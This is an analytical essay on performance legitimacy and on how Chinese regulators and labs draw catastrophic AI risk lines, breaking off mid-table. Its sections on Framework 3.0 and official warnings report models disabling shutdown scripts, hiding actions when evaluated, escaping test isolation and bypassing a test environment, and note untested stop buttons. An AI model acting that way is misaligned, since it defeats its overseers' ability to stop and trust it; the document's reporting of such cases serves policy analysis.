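# Performance Legitimacy and Authoritarian Authority over AI Risk Lines

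## What is performance legitimacy, and what would it mean for AI risk lines?

Performance legitimacy is authority that a government claims, or that people grant it, because of the results it delivers, such as economic growth, public order or safety. Political scientists use the term mainly for governments that hold no competitive elections, most often China's. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled there since 1949. According to official data cited by Babones in *Mandate from Heaven?*, the economy grew thirty-five-fold between 1978, when the Party began its market reforms, and 2018.

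The idea bears on artificial intelligence because governments have started to write risk lines. A risk line is a stated limit on an AI system's capability, behaviour or scale beyond which development, release or export must stop or meet extra conditions. The lines discussed here concern catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control over AI. In China, experts working for the party-state (the party and the government organs it directs) draw such lines without competitive elections or independent courts above them. They work chiefly through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the national committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260). One defence of their authority is that the Chinese state has earned the right to decide through its strong record. The scholars who developed the idea of performance legitimacy wrote about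 whole regimes, mostly with economic growth in mind, and did not propose applying it to AI.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Suppose the traffic lights fail at a junction and a retired engineer steps into the road and starts directing cars. Drivers take her for a city employee and obey. She has sociological legitimacy, which means people believe a ruler or rule-maker is entitled to decide. She may well lack normative legitimacy, which means actually having a moral right to decide, whatever people believe. A warden properly appointed by the city has normative legitimacy but lacks sociological legitimacy if drivers think the warden is an impostor.

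Suppose traffic moves faster under the engineer than it ever did under the lights. This may explain why drivers keep obeying her after they learn who she is. It is a separate question whether faster traffic gives her a right to fine a driver who ignores her, and a survey of drivers would not settle it.

Social scientists mostly study whether people believe a government is legitimate. Beetham (1991) describes *The Legitimation of Power* as social science more than normative philosophy, and says he wants to rescue the concept from confusion. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars of Soviet-type regimes had argued over whether communist governments could have legitimacy. Some held that these governments did create legitimacy among their citizens, while others answered that this stretched the concept and neglected its normative roots. They disagreed partly about which sense of the word to use, and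 the sentence "the party enjoys performance legitimacy" is ambiguous in the same way. It can report what Chinese people think or endorse the party's rule, and evidence of what people think does not by itself justify the endorsement.

### From Weber to Huntington

The German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* appeared after his death in 1920, treated legitimacy as a belief and named three grounds for it. People may obey because a ruler's position is ancient (traditional authority), because they are devoted to an exceptional person (charismatic authority), or because officials hold office under rules that people regard as valid (legal-rational authority). Weber did not list good results as a ground, but he came close in his account of charisma, where he argued that a leader who brings his followers no benefit soon loses them. One of his examples was the Chinese emperor, who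 could be obliged to do public penance after floods or droughts. That example reflects the Mandate of Heaven, the ancient Zhou dynasty's doctrine that Heaven confers the right to rule and can transfer it to someone else.

The modern term has no clear inventor. According to Babones, it began appearing in academic books and journals in the 1980s, and its use grew quickly after 1991, when the American political scientist Samuel Huntington built an argument on it. In *Democracy's Third Wave*, Huntington (1991) counted at least 30 countries that had moved to democracy between 1974 and 1990 and offered five causes. One was that, in a world that widely accepted democratic values, authoritarian governments had come to depend on successful performance and then failed to perform, usually in the economy and sometimes in war.

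Huntington thought that democracies depend less on results than authoritarian regimes do, because citizens blame the incumbents for failures and renew the system by voting them out. *The Third Wave* reports that in the last years of the Franco dictatorship, Spanish unemployment averaged about 3 percent and growth about 7 percent a year. In the first years of democracy, unemployment rose to 20 percent and growth fell below 2 percent. In 1978, 68 percent of Spaniards thought that democracy would allow the country to resolve its problems; by 1980 and 1981, more of them doubted this than believed it. Yet the share who called democracy the best system for Spain fell only from 77 percent in 1978 to 69 percent in 1980, then rose to 85 percent in 1983, after voters had replaced the government. Elections can help a democracy survive poor results, but they don't guarantee it. Huntington notes that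 German and Austrian democracy did not survive the Great Depression.

Huntington also warned that success can weaken a regime, which is part of what a section heading in *The Third Wave* calls the "performance dilemma". If a regime justifies itself by a task, such as ending an insurgency or lifting a country out of poverty, people have less reason to put up with it once the task is done. Growth also changes the people themselves. Huntington lists among the causes of democratisation the boom of the 1960s, which raised living standards, spread education and enlarged the urban middle class, and he thought that spectacular growth had created the economic basis for democracy in South Korea and Taiwan by the late 1980s. The political scientist Andrew Nathan reached a similar view from surveys in 14 Asian countries between 2001 and 2016, as summarised by Democracy Digest (2020). In his view, governments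 pursue modernisation to perform well, but modernisation runs counter to the traditional values that help to sustain authoritarian rule.

Singapore was already rich and undemocratic in 1990, and Huntington called it an anomaly. China has since become a much larger one. Huntington's dilemma sets no deadline, so the Chinese Communist Party's survival does not refute it, but a prediction that can always come true later is a weak basis for expecting anything in particular. The half of the dilemma about failure bears more directly on AI. If citizens cannot blame an official without blaming the regime, a serious accident under an official risk line threatens the regime as well as the people who drew the line. The regime then has a strong motive both to prevent such an accident and to conceal one that happens.

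### What scholars of China claim

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao made performance legitimacy part of a general theory. In *合法性的政治* ("The Politics of Legitimacy"), Zhao (2017) distinguishes three ideal types, pure forms that real states mix. Ideological legitimacy comes from values that the state upholds, and includes Weber's charismatic and traditional types. Procedural legitimacy comes from recognised political processes, such as regular competitive elections. Performance legitimacy, which is missing from Weber's types, comes from the state's capacity to provide public goods. Zhao keeps this scheme in his 2026 English-language book, *Politics of Legitimacy*.

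In Zhao's account, each type of legitimacy has its own weakness because each teaches people to expect something different from the state. A state whose people share its ideology is more capable, but also more likely to lead the country in the wrong direction. When legitimacy rests mainly on procedure, politics is orderly, but people will accept even a terrible decision if it was made in the recognised way. When it rests mainly on performance, people treat the state as a tool, and it must keep delivering results to a demanding public.

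Zhao set out the Chinese case in a 2009 article, *The Mandate of Heaven and Performance Legitimation in Historical and Contemporary China*. *Performance Legitimacy*, an essay in the Yale student magazine The Politic, quotes the article's central judgement that performance legitimacy is "intrinsically unstable" because it consists of concrete promises, and breaking one immediately causes a political crisis. The essay also draws on Zhao to explain that under Mao Zedong, ideology kept the party's legitimacy high even while its programmes caused economic disaster. By the mid-1980s, most urban Chinese no longer believed in communism, and the party had lost that ideological support.

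The political scientist Yuchao Zhu examined performance legitimacy in *"Performance Legitimacy" and China's Political Adaptation Strategy* (2011). As The Politic summarises him, the Chinese Communist Party first based its right to rule on popular consent to the revolution and on Marxist doctrine. Both weakened after Mao, and the party turned to concrete goals: growth, social stability, competent government and accountability. But a government that becomes more transparent makes its mistakes easier to see, so each improvement in accountability raises the standard for the next and can make legitimacy harder to keep. Publishing near-misses and test failures is part of running a risk line well, yet on Zhu's reasoning it would reduce the legitimacy that a performance-based government relied on to set the line. The South China Morning Post's *Communist Party powered by history?* gives a similar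 history, in which Deng Xiaoping's leadership adopted performance legitimacy as a pragmatic strategy after people had lost faith in communist ideology, and it includes national strength among the goals.

Other scholars doubt that the Chinese state's legitimacy depends so heavily on results. Holbig and Gilley (2010), in *Reclaiming Legitimacy in China*, studied how the party elite talked about its right to rule. They found appeals to growth and nationalism, but also to ideology, culture, better governance and the party's own version of democracy. Over time, the emphasis moved from the economy and the nation towards ideology and institutions. Deng and Guo (2011), in the edited volume *Reviving Legitimacy*, likewise list arguments from responsibility, morality and ideology as well as performance. If they are right, even an accurate finding that Chinese people accept the state's authority would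 not show how much of that acceptance was due to results.

In their 2015 article *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle*, Hongxing Yang and Dingxin Zhao examine how performance legitimacy affects policy. They reject explanations that credit China's growth to one good policy or institution. They argue that the state succeeded because it could change course when an earlier policy had bad side effects. It had to do so quickly because its legitimacy rested mainly on performance, and it was able to because it had a high degree of autonomy, which they trace to China's past.

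This is the most favourable account of the idea for applying it to safety, but it also shows a problem with doing so. The strength Yang and Zhao describe is that the state notices when a policy does harm and changes it. A state with that strength would be good at tightening rules on AI fraud or faulty medical software. But a limit on catastrophic risk has to be roughly right before the harm occurs, and being good at correcting mistakes is at best indirect evidence that a state can foresee them.

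Babones goes further than these critics and says that nobody in particular ever defined performance legitimacy, "much less demonstrated that it really exists". The complaint about definition is too harsh, given what Zhao and Zhu wrote, but the one about evidence is a fair challenge that only data on what Chinese citizens believe, and why, can answer.

### Output legitimacy

A related idea comes from the study of the European Union. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, most fully in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, or government by the people, from output legitimacy, or government for the people. Decisions have input legitimacy when they reflect what citizens want, and output legitimacy when they effectively promote the common welfare. Scharpf worried that voters have only a weak connection to decisions made in Brussels. Those decisions therefore need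 some other justification, which might come from solving problems that single countries cannot.

Scharpf's output legitimacy is easy to confuse with performance legitimacy, but he was arguing about when a decision deserves acceptance, whereas the China scholars mostly explain why people accept a regime. He was also writing about a different setting. He counted independent expertise among the arrangements that can produce good output, but European expert bodies work alongside elected parliaments and under courts that can strike down their decisions. These checks limit the damage when the experts are wrong or self-interested. A defender of Chinese risk lines who invokes "output legitimacy" would still have to show that results can justify those lines without such checks.

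### Technocratic authority and the rule of engineers

Technocratic authority is the power to make binding decisions, claimed on the basis of expert knowledge. It is easily confused with performance legitimacy, which rests on a record of results. A newly qualified surgeon can claim authority from her knowledge before she has any record, and a folk healer can point to a record without being able to explain it. The case for Chinese AI experts usually needs both, because it uses the state's record as evidence that the state picks competent people and listens to them.

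The picture of China as a state run by experts has a historical basis. During the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976), the party treated specialists with suspicion and sent many of them to do manual work. After 1978, Deng's leadership retired veterans of the revolution and promoted younger officials with degrees. Most of those degrees were technical, because the universities of the 1950s followed a Soviet model and trained many engineers, while subjects such as law and sociology shrank or disappeared. *Rise of the Red Engineers* (2009), a study of Tsinghua University by the sociologist Joel Andreas, describes a new ruling group that combined party membership with technical credentials. The share of top leaders with technical training peaked in 2002, when it included all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. Hu Jintao, for example, had studied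 hydraulic engineering, and Wen Jiabao had studied geology. The share fell from 2007 on as graduates in law, economics and other fields moved up.

This history shows that the leadership values technical competence and likes to present its decisions as technical, but it doesn't prove that experts hold authority in China because they are experts. Hu and Wen reached the top through party careers that the party could have stopped at any point, and a degree in hydraulic engineering gives no special insight into machine learning. Specialists who draft AI standards still work inside organs that answer to the party. When the party overrules them, it can no longer base its authority on their expertise, whether or not it can still base it on results.

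### The two judgements inside a risk line

A rule such as "Do not release a model that can do X" combines an estimate of how likely and how bad a harm is with a decision about how much of that risk to tolerate. In 1983 the US National Research Council, in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, advised agencies to keep the scientific assessment of a risk conceptually distinct from the choice of what to do about it.

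A simple model makes the structure visible. Let *p(x)* be the estimated yearly probability of a catastrophe if developers may release systems up to capability level *x*, and let *T* be the highest yearly probability that the authority will tolerate. If *p* rises with *x*, the line belongs at the level *x\** where

*p(x\*) = T*.

Suppose that the true probability is 1 in 1,000,000 at level 1, 1 in 100,000 at level 2 and 1 in 10,000 at level 3. An authority that tolerates 1 in 100,000 will draw the line at level 2, while one that has the same science but tolerates 1 in 10,000 will draw it at level 3. A third authority that tolerates only 1 in 100,000 but underestimates every probability by a factor of ten will also draw the line at level 3. An outsider who sees only the published limit cannot tell whether an authority chose to accept more risk or underestimated it.

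Expert knowledge bears mainly on *p*. No experiment can determine the correct *T*, which depends on what people stand to gain, who bears the danger and whether they agreed to it. For example, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, set the limit of tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk for the wider good of society. The outcome and the science are the same in both cases, but the public limit is stricter because it protects people who did not take the job.

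Estimating *p* and setting *T* are not fully separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements even when they only accept or reject a hypothesis, because how sure they must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we demand much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. AI evaluators face the same choice when they decide how many failed attempts by a model show that it cannot help to build a weapon. This makes purely expert authority harder to justify, since the people who estimate *p* also settle part of the tolerance without announcing it.

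### The argument in four premises

With these pieces in place, the case for authority over AI risk lines on the ground of results comes out as follows.

1. The authority has delivered good results.
2. Those results show that it will draw AI risk lines well.
3. Drawing the lines better than others would gives it a right to bind firms.
4. That right reaches people abroad.

The premise about past results is a historical claim. Anyone making it has to specify which results count, since the party's record includes both famine and growth. The state must also have caused those results, rather than households, firms or good timing. Admirers of Chinese growth tend to assume both points.

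Using past results to justify authority over AI risk lines assumes that success at one kind of task predicts success at another. That inference is strongest when the tasks are similar and feedback comes quickly. Neither condition holds when the past success is in growth policy and the new task is preventing rare disasters. The inference also has to cover both judgements in a risk line, the estimate of the risk and the choice of how much risk to tolerate. A record of accurate forecasts could support trust in the estimate. It is much less clear what record could show that someone chooses the right tolerance for others, unless people already agree on what a good choice looks like.

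A good record might show that an authority would do well, but the premise about binding firms requires that it do better than others would. Evidence about China alone cannot establish this, because it requires a comparison with alternatives such as foreign regulators or the developers themselves.

With the premise about binding firms, the argument moves from fact to morality. If someone is better at making a decision, that is plainly a reason to take their advice. Philosophers of authority disagree about when, if ever, it also gives that person a right to be obeyed, which was the difficulty with the engineer at the junction and her fines. The last premise extends this right over people who never lived under the authority and may have received none of the benefits in its record. Still, a Chinese limit on a model that anyone can download could affect what those people can use and what dangers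 they face.

The sociological claim is separate from all four. It holds that people in China accept that state experts may draw AI risk lines, and that they accept it because the state delivers results. This claim is logically independent of the moral argument, which could succeed even in a country where nobody believed it. Acceptance matters in practice because a regulator that firms and citizens trust needs fewer inspectors and less force. Some would argue from consent that acceptance itself gives a government the right to decide, but that argument would apply equally to a government with poor results that people accepted.

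The claim about belief also has a problem specific to safety. If Zhao is right that people who judge a state by its performance treat it as an instrument, they need to see what it delivers. People can easily see the products that a limit on dangerous AI delays and the growth it reduces, but not the disaster it may prevent.

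## Who draws AI risk lines in China, and how binding are they?

Leaders of the Communist Party set the aims of AI regulation, the CAC turns those aims into a programme, and TC260 writes the technical texts with research institutes and companies. By early November 2026, this process had produced detailed warnings about catastrophic risk but, as far as the public record shows, no binding rule requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. The testable limits Chinese regulators already apply mostly concern the content models produce.

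### From the Party leadership to the drafters

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision. A few months later, one of the country's seven top officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety consultancy with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to a syndicated report on NDTV. Such statements give officials a direction but leave them to work out what it requires.

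The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does most of that work. Its staff also serves as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, so a company that deals with the CAC as its AI regulator is also dealing with a Party organ.

The Standardization Administration, the government agency for technical standards, formed TC260, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). In practice the committee works under the CAC's guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the committee's yearly framework updates to keep its influence over AI policy. The official notice of the latest update, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two lead drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology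 centre, both of which belong to the CAC. Universities, other institutes and companies also took part, and OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, counts 26 organisations in all. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of the previous version.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the technology industry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handles economic planning, also help shape the rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), as central to standards, safety evaluations and company commitments. Agencies sometimes work together. For example, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission co-wrote MIIT's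 *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which governs how China plans its AI standards. Agencies also duplicate each other's work. MIIT's technical committee on AI has started its own project on security requirements for AI agents, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, although TC260 made agent safety a priority for 2026.

The list of drafters partly supports a claim of technocratic authority, because it shows that people with relevant knowledge took part, including engineers from companies that build the models. But their judgement may not have prevailed, since the CAC guided the work and two of its institutes led the drafting. The companies also have a stake in where limits are set, so their involvement is a possible source of bias.

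### What makes a standard binding

China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, recognises two kinds of national standard. A mandatory standard carries the prefix GB, and nobody may produce, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails it. The law reserves these standards for a few purposes, including protecting life, health and national security, so a limit on catastrophic AI risk would easily qualify. Central government departments draft them, and the State Council (China's cabinet) or a body it authorises issues them. One mandatory AI standard has applied since September 2025, but it covers how providers must label AI-generated content.

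A recommended standard carries the prefix GB/T. A company may ignore it unless a law, regulator or contract requires it, or the company has publicly claimed to follow it. Guiding technical documents (GB/Z) are weaker and usually cover technology that is changing too fast for a settled standard. TC260 also issues practice guides and frameworks outside this numbering. These create no legal duty, and Mark (2024) advised companies in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* that the first framework was "non-binding yet helpful guidance".

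The difference between recommended and mandatory standards is smaller in practice than it looks in the statute. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. Regulators look to TC260's texts to decide what counts as passing the assessment, so a company that falls short of a voluntary text may fail to get a registration it legally needs. The business advisory publication China Briefing describes the same pattern across China's data and cybersecurity laws. It also reports that the CAC had registered more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025.

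These texts can be precise. In its 2024 technical document on generative AI services, TC260 told providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and ensure that at least 90 percent of the model's answers were acceptable, so a developer can tell whether a model has passed. The recommended standard that followed in April 2025 lists 31 security risks in five categories, the first of which is violation of core socialist values, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. TC260 has therefore shown that it can write a numerical line for content, backed by a registration system.

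The interim measures also exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This gap matters more for catastrophic risk than for content. A check before launch makes sense for forbidden text, which does its harm once the public can use the model. But a model could escape its developer's control during training or testing, before any duty to register arises.

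### Loss of control and weapons in the three frameworks

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The introduction presents the framework as a way to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into effect and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The framework explicitly describes a loss-of-control scenario. In NDTV's summary, TC260 could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. TC260 also warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical arms.

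Framework 2.0 followed in September 2025. TC260 now said that an AI's intelligence might leap suddenly and unexpectedly far before the bid for resources and power, and it added a governance principle on preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix asked for human control at critical stages, with humans making the final decision, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260 also became more specific about weapons, warning that terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through systems that look up documents while answering. It advised developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training sets. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the update's most important changes.

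These countermeasures specify what developers should install or remove, but not how well the changes must work. A developer who adds a stop button has followed the advice on circuit breakers, even if nobody has checked whether a capable model could disable the button. Removing weapons data from training is sensible, but the framework includes no test of what the finished model can still help someone do.

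TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. It relies less on hypothetical future scenarios than Framework 1.0 did. One box cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, and of models that hid what they had done once they noticed they were being evaluated. It adds that some models broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

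Chinese officials kept up these warnings through the autumn. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said on 1 September that frontier models bypassing their test environments and attacking real systems called for particular vigilance, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* headlined its 10 September brief with the regulator's warnings about loss of control and about AI combined with biology. The problem also affects Chinese models. NDTV reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute in August. The warnings show that Chinese regulators take the danger seriously, but governments can take years to turn such concern into limits.

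### What Framework 3.0 asks for

In the opening paragraph of principles in Framework 3.0, TC260 gives development and safety equal weight, then calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing safety risks the "starting point and goal" (出发点和落脚点). An authority that puts innovation first would presumably tolerate a higher probability of catastrophe, *T*, than one that puts safety first. TC260 gives no figure for *T*, and its wording could support either ranking. The first principle also promises timely measures against risks to human survival, while giving developers room to make and correct mistakes.

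In the same paragraph, TC260 calls for active research into consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is the clearest sign that the line does not yet exist, since a committee that had already agreed on a limit would not need to ask for research on one. The call still matters because it puts catastrophic risk on the official agenda by name and implies that the guidelines should rest on agreement. TC260 does not say whose agreement, though it repeatedly appeals for international cooperation in the framework.

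Principle 1.5, on preventing loss of control, calls for stronger precautions against agents that behave uncontrollably, and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. This aim is demanding, but it cannot serve as a test because TC260 does not define the point at which control has failed. For example, it is unclear whether a model that ignores one instruction in a thousand counts as under control.

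Risk grading comes closer to a line. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, TC260 first added grading principles in Framework 2.0. Version 3.0 again puts them in an appendix. Evaluators grade a risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed, then match the precautions to the grade. OhmyNews reports five levels, with detailed rules to follow for each industry. Neither the principles nor the three grading dimensions contain a probability, test score or amount of computing power, so two competent evaluators could grade the same model differently without either breaking a rule.

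The framework's breadth adds to the difficulty. TC260's list of AI's inherent safety risks includes supply cut-offs by countries that use export controls against others. Such cut-offs are a real concern for Chinese companies, but they are a dispute between governments, and machine learning expertise is not enough to decide how they should rank against an escaped model.

The framework still matters. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies even though it is not mandatory law, in an interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Sheehan and Singer compared the previous version with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework and expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Their forecast looks reasonable because,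 in the case of content rules, a technical document became a national standard in little more than a year.

Testing is the weaker part of the system. An official quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a combination of company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says that regular professional testing still has gaps, including tests of how well safety guardrails hold. His comment is significant because his centre helped draft the framework. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) also warns that safety evaluation is becoming harder and that defences remain exploratory.

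In July 2026 an MIIT-led research centre began recruiting partners to build a national AI safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. According to the centre's notice, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same totals as in the 2025 standard on generative AI. It could usefully measure how easily users break a model's guardrails, but none of the six dimensions is a dangerous capability such as helping to build a weapon.

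### Grading a hypothetical model

On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft national standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. According to China Briefing, evaluators first classify an application by its setting, task, capability and autonomy. They then weigh the likelihood and severity of each risk and assign one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The overall grade is the highest level that applies.

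Suppose a company sells a system that plans experiments and operates the robots in a drug laboratory, and tests suggest it could also help someone make a dangerous virus. The setting is health care, the task is autonomous control, and the degree of autonomy is high. The draft groups risks into five domains. The levels below are invented for illustration.

| Domain | Assumed finding | Level |
|---|---|---|
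| Cyber systems | An intruder could plausibly take over equipment in one building | 3, relatively serious |
| Information | The system sometimes puts errors into laboratory reports | 2, general |
| Physical world | Help with a virus is unlikely but could lead to many deaths | 4, major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | A few trained specialists use the system | 1, low |
| Ethics | Experiments may involve patients' tissue or data | 2, general |

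If the highest-level rule works across domains, as its wording suggests, the system's grade is

max(3, 2, 4, 1, 2) = 4,

which is "major". An average would come to 2.4 and hide the virus behind several minor concerns. For catastrophic risk the maximum is clearly the better rule.

The score of 4 is the weak point. A second team might agree that the virus would be a disaster but judge the system much less likely to help anyone make it. If that team enters a 3 for the physical world, the overall grade falls to "relatively serious" because of that one probability estimate. Few past cases exist to base the estimate on, so the disagreement could last a long time.

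The draft also grades applications, but some dangers come with the underlying model, whatever the application. If the company built the same model into a customer-service chatbot, the grade might well be lower because the setting and the task would both look harmless. If it released the model with open weights, it could not know which applications others would build. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open models and that developers cannot fix every copy.

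Even if the draft were adopted unchanged, a grade of "major" would not by itself stop a release. National standards of this type are usually recommended rather than mandatory. China Briefing says the levels could later trigger heavier filing, assessment or licensing duties, and that state-owned companies may ask for compliance in tenders before then. It gives the comment deadline as 13 September 2027, but 13 September 2026 seems more likely because it is exactly 60 days after publication.

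In *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, Song Hualin, a law professor at Nankai University, argues that legislation should first define the risk-grading system in broad terms. Agencies would then write the detailed criteria through procedures meant to be both democratic and rational. A high grade could lead to licensing or prohibition, and a low one only to filing or disclosure. For AI, TC260 is writing the criteria before any statute has set the consequences of each grade. This lets the rules keep pace with the technology, but it also lets a technical committee make choices that Song thinks should be subject to limits set by the legislature.

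### Rules for AI agents

China has moved furthest towards binding limits on loss of control in its rules for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first systematic Chinese treatment of agents as a subject of governance in their own right. The three bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

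Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a commentary for companies, classes the new rules on AI agents as a policy document, although news reports often describe them as requirements. Under Chinese law, a policy document cannot create fines, so a regulator could punish a careless developer only for breaching some other law. The policy's practical effect comes more from the next steps it sets for officials. It supports mandatory standards for agents in fields such as health care, transport and public safety.

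China is already drafting a broader mandatory standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India. Once in force, it would make at least some limits on agents legally binding under the Standardization Law. Its effect on catastrophic risk would depend on its content. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a preparatory report on agent standards that deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The mandatory standard would contain a real risk line if it set a pass mark for intervention, such as requiring that an operator can halt the agent in every one of a fixed number of trials.

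Industry has also produced its own gradings. In June 2026 Xinhua's website, CAICT and other organisations published a voluntary guide that sorts AI assistants into levels L1 to L5. L5 means the strongest protection, whereas the fifth level in TC260's draft means the gravest danger, so the two scales are easy to confuse. The guide includes test methods, and Xinhua's report on its release lists document reviews, configuration checks and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

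On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a self-discipline pact for AI agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) lists eight measures, most of which concern trust, compatibility between companies' agents and users' rights. The security measure calls for risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs when an agent behaves abnormally. The signatories can decide what counts as abnormal, at least until the mandatory standard arrives.

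### Plans for legislation

China took a comprehensive AI law off its legislative agenda in 2025 in favor of pilots, standards and narrower rules. The revised Cybersecurity Law includes a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause introduced no new legal requirements. The same newsletter reports that new standards guidance on responding to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly.

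Officials have since become more ambitious. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said the commission was speeding up legislation to cover AI from development to operation, including data, algorithms and computing power. According to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, the plans include safety standards, transition periods for companies and trial schemes in particular industries. Developers would have to strengthen risk management and disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also said China would keep encouraging open AI development during the five-year plan ending in 2030.

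The speech's most important promise for catastrophic risk is to cover development, which would close the gap left by the 2023 measures. Mandatory incident disclosure would also give evaluators evidence they now lack. But Wang named no capability at which development must stop, and a plan to speed up legislation can take years to produce a law. The commitment to openness will complicate any limit, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after discovering that it has a dangerous ability.

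### Red and yellow lines outside the regulators

The Chinese text that comes closest to a true risk line has no legal force. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning signs. Its risk areas include cyber attacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing the red line calls for suspending development, deployment or both.

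In a technical report that summer, the laboratory also applied the scheme to existing models. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyber attacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, as were some reasoning models for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. That result is compatible with either zone, so classifying the models still requires judgement after testing.

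Those results are now old. Concordia AI launched a new version of its public risk monitor in July 2026, and reported in the headline of its August update in *AI Safety in China* that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. No Chinese regulation imposes consequences when a model crosses a line in a private monitor. The developer may pause and the CAC may take notice, but neither has to.

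In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They made procedural promises to set up safety teams and test their models for weaknesses. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, had gone further in May 2024 as the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Those signatories promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

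Firm limits also have support close to the Party. Weng Chunlu wrote *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) as a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. He asks what an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl would look like and proposes safety thresholds and designs for the worst case. A student's article is not policy, but it shows that someone can argue for hard limits in the Party's own vocabulary of "bottom-line thinking".

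### The lines side by side

The table gives the position in early November 2026.

| Line | Author | Legal force | How evaluators test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content requirements for generative AI (2025) | TC260 | Recommended standard; regulators use it when companies register services | Samples of test questions with pass rates |
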